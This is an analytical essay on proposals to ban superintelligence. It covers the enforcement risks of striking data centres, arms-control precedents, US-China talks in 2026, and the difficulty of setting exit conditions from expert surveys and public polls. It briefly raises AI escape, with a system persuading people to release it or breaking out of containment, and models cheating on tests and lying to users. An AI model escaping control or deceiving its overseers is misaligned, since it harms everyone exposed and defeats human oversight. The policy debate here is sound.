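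A threat to bomb data centres is most believable from leaders who are certain that letting the project continue would be worse. That certainty is dangerous if the evidence is poor. Suppose a leader thinks that a forbidden project has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, that bombing it has a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the project certainly exists, bombing is the smaller risk. If the chance that it exists is only one in five, the chance of catastrophe from it falls to 2 per cent, and bombing is the larger risk.

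Governments can use force on the basis of mistaken intelligence, as the United States and Britain did in 2003 when they invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. Force can also reduce what inspectors know. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors lost track of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Bombing a data centre could similarly lead a government to hide the next one it builds.

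### The arms-control record

Earlier treaties give some idea of how often states cheat and how others respond.

| Treaty | What it limited | How others checked | Who cheated | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | battleships and aircraft carriers of five navies, and the size of cruisers | no inspectors; spies and naval attachés | Japan and Italy understated the weight of cruisers | no penalty; Japan left at the end of 1936 |
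| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | nuclear weapons, except in five states | inspectors account for declared nuclear material | Iraq, Libya and North Korea had secret programmes; inspectors found Iran in breach of its safeguards duties | Iraq: inspections and bombing; Libya gave up; North Korea left and built bombs; Iran: sanctions, a deal, then air strikes |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | all biological weapons | no inspectors | the Soviet Union | Russia admitted it in 1992; no penalty |
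| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | all chemical weapons | inspectors visit factories and watch stockpiles being destroyed | Syria and, according to Western governments, Russia | air strikes on Syria; sanctions and expulsions for Russia |

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty is the closest match for a compute cap. It limited large, expensive ships that only a few countries could build, and the United States, Britain and Japan scrapped dozens of battleships because of it. The navies then competed in cruisers, whose number it did not limit, much as AI companies could move their computing from training to running models. Rivals had time to respond when Japan left, because it had to give two years' notice and its next battleship, the *Yamato*, took four years to build. A country that left an AI treaty with its chips intact might need only weeks for a forbidden training run. Scher and colleagues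 admit that destroying the chips and their factories would give the world a decade or more of warning, but they chose to keep the chips so that existing AI services could continue.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and probably did keep the number of nuclear states low. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built bombs, and North Korea built its own after leaving. The treaty can still reasonably be called a success, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A ban on superintelligence that four countries evaded would be a complete failure if its supporters are right about the danger, since one system could be enough to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even North Korea has not used its bombs, because it knows nobody would win. That is a good reason to expect countries to hold back from using a weapon, but it did not stop North Korea from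 building one, and the danger with superintelligence lies in building it.

The treaties on biological and chemical weapons suggest that states give up weapons more easily when they don't value them much. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, when nuclear weapons already provided a much stronger deterrent. States would find it harder to give up a superintelligence that obeyed its owner, because they would all want one. A superintelligence that escaped control would be more like a germ that infected the army that released it. How well the analogy fits therefore depends on whether a superintelligence could be controlled, which is also the disagreement behind the payoff table.

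The treaty's challenge inspections are modeled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. No member requested one in that convention's first 25 years. Accusing another government is awkward, and the accuser looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. Even when there is good evidence of cheating, a powerful ally can block action against the country responsible. In 2017 Russia used its veto to end a UN inquiry that had blamed Syria for a sarin attack.

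### Where the United States and China stand

In September 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American name refers to AI in general and doesn't mean the two governments are discussing a ban.

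On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would be useful for a treaty, since inspectors from both countries would have to agree on what a model can do.

Nine days later, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not let anyone "control or stifle" the technology, as A News reported in *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called AI "almost completely good" but said people had to manage its "bad elements" carefully. He clearly refused the kind of treaty Scher and colleagues want, but he did not refuse all cooperation.

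Xi said in the summer that AI should be "always under human control" and called for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He repeated the point about human control when he met Trump in Shenzhen. These statements are friendlier to regulation than Trump's, but they don't commit China to stopping anything. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but Chinese companies may see things differently. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, according to Roussel and colleagues.

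The most specific result of the Shenzhen meeting concerns armies. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This restricts how armies use AI but doesn't limit the power of the AI that companies build. Neither country has proposed a limit on training. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

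### The objection about China

The most common political objection to a national ban is that it would give a rival the lead. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Roussel and colleagues quote, wrote that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

Supporters of a treaty mostly concede this, which is why they want to stop both countries at the same time. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is more vulnerable to this objection because it would stop American companies first and call for negotiations afterwards. Congress could instead write a ban that took effect only when China accepted matching limits. That would protect the American lead but let the race continue until China agreed.

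Racing may not protect the American lead either. Katzke and Futerman argue that if Chinese spies can steal the work of an American superintelligence project, the lead will disappear. If they can't, China may fear permanent defeat and attack the project before it succeeds. For that to happen, China would have to believe that the project will work while there is still time to stop it. But anyone who says that superintelligence would decide the fate of the world should expect China to act as if that were true.

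### The objection about global authority

A treaty that allowed chip tracking, interviews with scientists and air strikes would concentrate a lot of power. Scher and colleagues respond to worries about surveillance by arguing that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more, and that argument applies here too. The technical body they propose would have no army and would pass its information to governments that could act on it.

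This reduces the danger of a world government, but it leaves two countries in charge of everyone else. The United States and China could block any finding against themselves and still approve action against India or Brazil. Other states have lived with a similar inequality, and complained about it, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons in 1968. The AI treaty would at least restrict American and Chinese companies too. Its council could also admit more members, which would make it fairer but slower, and if each member had a veto, it might never agree to act.

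### Starting without everyone

Supporters of a ban say it does not need every country's consent to begin, though many people think it is unrealistic because some country will always refuse. A few countries control the supply of advanced chips, so a coalition of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could offer chips and AI services to countries that accepted inspection and refuse them to the rest. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract or pressure nearly every other state. They propose building up to the full treaty in stages, starting with openness and confidence-building measures.

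Cutting off a country's chip supply would probably work against most countries, because a government without its own chip industry could not train a frontier model for long. China is the exception because it already has enough chips to break the treaty's cap and can make more. The coalition could slow China down but not stop it.

China would also have to decide whether the coalition was a safety measure or a trade weapon. If American companies kept training larger models while their government denied chips to China, Beijing would reasonably conclude that the aim was to win the race. The coalition could make a better case that its aim was safety by accepting the same limits and inspectors at home, which would mean giving up some of the lead that Trump wants to keep.

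## When the ban would end

A country that gives up its lead in AI will want to know how long the limits will last. The Statement on Superintelligence would keep the ban until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in, but it has no test for either. Although a one-sentence demand can omit these tests, a statute or treaty needs them because a developer will eventually claim that both conditions hold, and an official will have to accept or reject the claim.

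### What scientists would have to agree on

The Statement's signatories disagree about what "safely and controllably" means. In the press release by Hardin, Yoshua Bengio says researchers must learn to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misuse or because they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The actor Stephen Fry says there that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If Fry is right, no evidence could meet the condition. The blogger thezvi, who also signed, is less demanding in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He doesn't think anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, but he thinks people can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

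An acceptable level of risk has to be stated as a number. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War. British safety regulators say an industrial site should not expose a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death in a year. Taking a 1 per cent risk once is like living at that limit for a century, except that everyone on earth would be exposed at the same time.

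Choosing the scientists is just as awkward. Staff at the leading laboratories know the systems best, but many own shares that would rise sharply if the ban ended. Academics are more independent but have less access to the largest models. During a long ban, people who wanted to build superintelligence would also leave for other work, and those who stayed might be more cautious than today's researchers.

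"Broad" agreement can't mean agreement among nearly everyone. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a small poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which 5.9 per cent said superintelligence already exists. If a rule required 95 per cent agreement, researchers could fall short of it even on whether superintelligence exists yet.

Someone also has to declare the result. Climate science has the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists write assessments and whose member governments approve the summary line by line. The panel published its first report in 1990 and did not call human influence on warming "unequivocal" until 2021. The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, but companies would object to its role because its chair, Bengio, signed the demand for a ban.

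### Trying some rules on a real survey

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and the analysis used 1,580 responses.

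In answer to one question, respondents gave a median chance of 10 per cent that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. AI Impacts also pooled answers from 1,489 people to three versions of the question. Of these people, 51 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. The next table applies four possible exit rules to these figures.

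| Ban ends if | What the survey found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of respondents put the risk below 1% | at most 49% did | ban stays |
| more than half put it below 10% | 49% did | ban stays, narrowly |
| more than half put it at 10% or less | at least half did, probably many more | ban probably ends |
| two thirds put it below 25% | 74% did | ban ends |

The strictest rule is far from being met. Since 51 per cent of respondents gave a figure of at least 10 per cent, at least 41 in every 100 would have to cut their estimates more than tenfold. The two middle rules differ only in whether an answer of exactly 10 per cent counts, which would probably decide the outcome because people tend to answer in round numbers. The sampling error is about 2.5 percentage points either way, so the true share behind the survey's 49 per cent could be above or below half.

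Opinion also changes. The median was 5 per cent in the 2023 survey, so a rule that required 5 per cent or less would have ended the ban that year and restored it a year later, by which time somebody might have built the system.

The same rule can give opposite results with different panels. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) mentions a forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3 per cent. That was the median for the AI specialists in 2022. The superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, gave about 0.4 per cent. If the ban ended once the median fell below 1 per cent, a panel of the specialists would keep it in place and a panel of the superforecasters would end it. Both figures cover extinction alone, which partly explains why they are lower than the AI Impacts median. The superforecasters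 have a poor record on AI. They gave it a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year.

The answer also depends on how much harm "safely" allows. IDM mainly covers a panel of 272 experts convened by MIT researchers, who counted as a catastrophe anything that caused more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports that the figure for AI acquiring dangerous capabilities was 21.5 per cent. Even with cost-effective precautions, all 24 risks stayed above 5 per cent. If "safely" meant avoiding harm on that scale, even ordinary AI would fail the test.

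None of these surveys covers what an official would need to know, which is the risk if a particular developer built a particular system with particular safeguards. The AI Impacts question covers whatever happens in the future, including the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence. A researcher who expected a ban to hold would therefore give a low estimate of the risk, and an effective ban could meet its own exit condition without anyone having made superintelligence safer. Once the survey had legal force, respondents who wanted the ban to end, or to last, would have a reason to distort their answers.

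### Which public, and how to ask it

The campaign's main evidence of public opinion is a poll by its own organiser, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveyed 2,000 American adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025, a few weeks before it released the Statement. The institute reported that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent supported the status quo, which the institute describes as "fast, unregulated development", a description few people would choose for any powerful technology.

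The 64 per cent combines two views on whether a ban should ever end. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30 per cent of respondents said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34 per cent would allow it once it is confirmed that people can control it and make it safe. Only the second group supports the Statement's conditional ban, since the first wants a permanent one.

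Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, subtracted the 5 per cent from 100 and said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't show that, since someone who rejects unregulated development may still want the United States to develop superintelligence first under strict rules. In the institute's longer analysis, nearly three quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until it was proven safe. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third supported both.

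An independent poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC also produced a figure of 64 per cent, but for a different question. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported in October that 64 per cent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. These results support the campaign's claim that people across party lines are worried, but they don't show support for a ban, because people can think AI is developing too fast without wanting superintelligence banned.

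Campaigners and companies could each find support in other polls from the same autumn. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few of 2,051 adults wanted AI stopped completely, and that most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in which a third of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. The share was 40 per cent among Democrats and 24 per cent among Republicans. The CBS question was about AI in general, so someone could oppose stopping AI and still support a ban on superintelligence.

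Any rule based on polls would also need a threshold. Suppose scientists announced a consensus tomorrow and every respondent accepted it except the 30 per cent who said "never". Support for ending the ban would reach 70 per cent. With a threshold of 75 per cent, the ban would last until some of the "never" group changed their minds or died. With a threshold of 60 per cent, it could end as soon as most of the others trusted the scientists.

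All these polls are American, though a superintelligence that escaped control would kill people in other countries too. A worldwide vote is hardly practical, and many governments don't hold free votes. A treaty would probably have to let each government speak for its own citizens, in which case "public buy-in" would mean little more than ratification.

Legislatures can give a different answer from polls. Stan reported that about 70 British MPs and peers had asked for a ban, which is about one in twenty members of the two Houses. If the absence of a ban counted as consent, Britain and the United States would already have consented. A referendum would show consent more clearly. In 1978, Austria asked voters whether to switch on a completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. A little over 50 per cent voted no, and it has never run.

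Austrians could have changed their minds about the power station later, whichever way they had voted, but the public could not withdraw its consent to superintelligence once somebody had built one. That is a good reason to ask for consent more than once beforehand. Sweden amends its constitution by having parliament pass the same text twice, with a general election in between, and a superintelligence law could be passed the same way. This would guard against a brief wave of enthusiasm, but it could delay the decision by up to four years.

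### Proving safety without building the system

Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, dislikes the clause on when the ban would end more than the ban itself. In an exchange that thezvi reprints, Ball says he would have stayed silent if the Statement had said "we shouldn't do this ever". He objects to waiting until superintelligence is proven safe, because he doesn't see how existing research could proceed in practice. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement, because he had assumed the clause was a concession to people like Ball.

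A serious objection is that the ban can't end. The most direct evidence that a superintelligence was safe would come from testing it, but the ban forbids anyone to build one to test.

Developers could collect evidence from weaker systems instead. They could show, for example, that a method stops today's models from cheating on tests and lying to users, then check whether it still works on somewhat stronger ones. A method that can't control a weak model has little chance with a strong one, but success on a weak model is much less informative. Scher and colleagues expect far harder problems to appear only at advanced levels, where humanity could not recover from a mistake. Their proposed treaty would widen the gap between the models tested and those advanced systems, because it would keep new models well below the strongest current ones.

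Scientists have sometimes settled a question of safety by calculation. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they went ahead after calculating that burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it. But in 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium when they calculated the yield. The physicists in both cases had well-tested equations, and nobody has anything comparable for predicting what a model will do from its weights.

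One of Ball's critics replied that developers can prove safety before building. A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a program obeys its specification. Researchers in Australia completed one in 2009 for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years. A model with hundreds of billions of weights is far larger, but the lack of a specification may be a bigger problem. Engineers could write down exactly what seL4 should do, but nobody has done that for "does not harm people". A proof that a model never sends data over a network would be useful and more realistic, but it wouldn't meet Bengio's standard.

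AI might do the safety research itself. Scher and colleagues call it irresponsible to rely on this, because early AGIs may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and systems that could solve it may already be dangerous. The treaty would also forbid building those systems.

These replies reduce the uncertainty but don't remove it, so the first superintelligence would still be an experiment. The ban can end only if governments accept some remaining risk, so the number in the exit condition matters a great deal. Supporters who won't accept any risk should say that they want a permanent ban. Many of them might be comfortable with that, as would the 30 per cent of Americans who said "never". A permanent ban would mean giving up whatever a safe superintelligence could have done, perhaps including disease cures that ordinary AI tools can't find.

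### How other moratoria ended

A reader commenting under thezvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the Statement's two conditions. Probably none did before people started using it, but few were thought capable of killing everyone. A fairer comparison is with research and industries that people deliberately stopped. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, supports a moratorium under the Statement's terms and notes that governments have agreed on contentious issues before (Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*). Some of those agreements have ended, in very different ways, and others are still in force.

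| Moratorium | What would end it | Who would decide | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | better knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain them | biologists | replaced by safety guidelines after about seven months |
| Commercial whaling, agreed 1982 | a scientific review by 1990, then new catch limits | three quarters of the voting governments | still in force |
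| Heritable genome editing, 2015 | safety, and "broad societal consensus" | nobody named | no agreed end |
| US funding for some experiments on dangerous viruses, 2014 | a new federal review process | US government | ended in 2017 |

The recombinant DNA moratorium avoided the circularity problem. Biologists didn't have to prove that every experiment was harmless, because they could do the riskier ones in sealed laboratories, using weakened bacteria that would die outside. Containment is less reassuring for an AI system that might persuade people to release it or break out on its own.

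The biologists consulted few outsiders, and some of the public objected later. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of local citizens to study them. The board heard from scientists on both sides for several months and recommended allowing the work under extra safeguards. The council accepted the recommendation in 1977. This process is perhaps the best model for informed public consent, though it covered one city and a risk that turned out to be small.

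Whaling shows what can happen when only one of the two conditions is met. The International Whaling Commission's scientists developed and recommended a cautious method for setting catch limits. In 1993 the commission declined to adopt it, and the head of the scientific committee resigned in protest. Many governments opposed whaling regardless of what the scientists found about whale numbers. Norway resumed commercial hunting that year under a formal objection, and Japan left the commission in 2019. An AI treaty with the same history would have members, some of them with chips, who thought the ban's supporters had broken their word.

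Genome editing is the closest match for the Statement. At a summit in 2015, scientists said it would be irresponsible to make heritable changes to human embryos until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" for the proposed use. Nobody defined that consensus or named a body to decide when it had been reached. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Later proposals moved towards a fixed term. In 2019 a group of scientists suggested a moratorium of perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself, and in 2025 several gene-therapy organisations asked for ten years. A fixed term is easy to apply, but it ends on the chosen date even if nobody has learned anything.

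The pause on virus research was the simplest to end, because the government only had to write a review process. It ended as planned once the process was written, even though scientists had not agreed that the experiments were safe.

### Conditional and permanent bans

The pause in the American bill would end in the same way, once a new department had written its rules. The sponsors want the country's "most knowledgeable scientists" to develop these rules, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The scientists would not have to agree that advanced AI was safe for the pause to end. The bill's other half, the ban on superintelligence, would be permanent.

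Even a permanent statute lasts only until Congress repeals it. A new majority and a willing president could do that quickly, without consulting scientists. They could repeal a conditional ban just as easily, but it could also end without a new law if an official declared that its conditions had been met. Some supporters of the American ban may not see it as permanent. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill and called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

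Scher and colleagues take a position between these two. They suggest that governments might lift the halt once researchers have been solving alignment problems for years, an established consensus holds that their methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse are in place. Governments might also require progress on unemployment and the concentration of power. These conditions are more informative than the Statement's but still have no numbers. The treaty's thresholds are adjustable, so governments could raise the training cap a little, watch the results for a few years and then decide whether to raise it again. That is a better way to gather evidence than ending the ban in a single decision, although nobody could recall the models trained during a step that proved to be a mistake.

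The three approaches would give companies different reasons to pay for safety research. A company under the Statement's ban could eventually sell superintelligence if it convinced the scientists, so it would have a strong motive to fund safety research, but an equally strong one to fund research that made its product look safe, as tobacco companies did for decades. Independent grants and a rule that companies publish failed experiments would help counter that bias.

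Under the American ban, a company that proved superintelligence was safe still couldn't legally sell it. The company would need safety research to get its weaker models approved, and some of that research would also apply to superintelligence. But it might decide that lobbying for repeal was a cheaper way to reach the market. Governments would have to pay for research on superintelligence itself, and would have reason to, because someone might build it illegally.

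The treaty would weaken the commercial motive too. One condition its drafters suggest is that a single, globally monitored project build the system, so the company that solved alignment might not get to use the solution. That would reduce the pressure to claim too early that alignment was solved. It would also leave the treaty's governments to pay for most of the work, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they prefer a long one because leaders could always shorten it.

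A ban could also end because it was failing. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government that believed a rival was a year from building it would be unlikely to wait for a survey of scientists, and would get no guidance from a treaty that provided only for ending the ban once superintelligence could be built safely.
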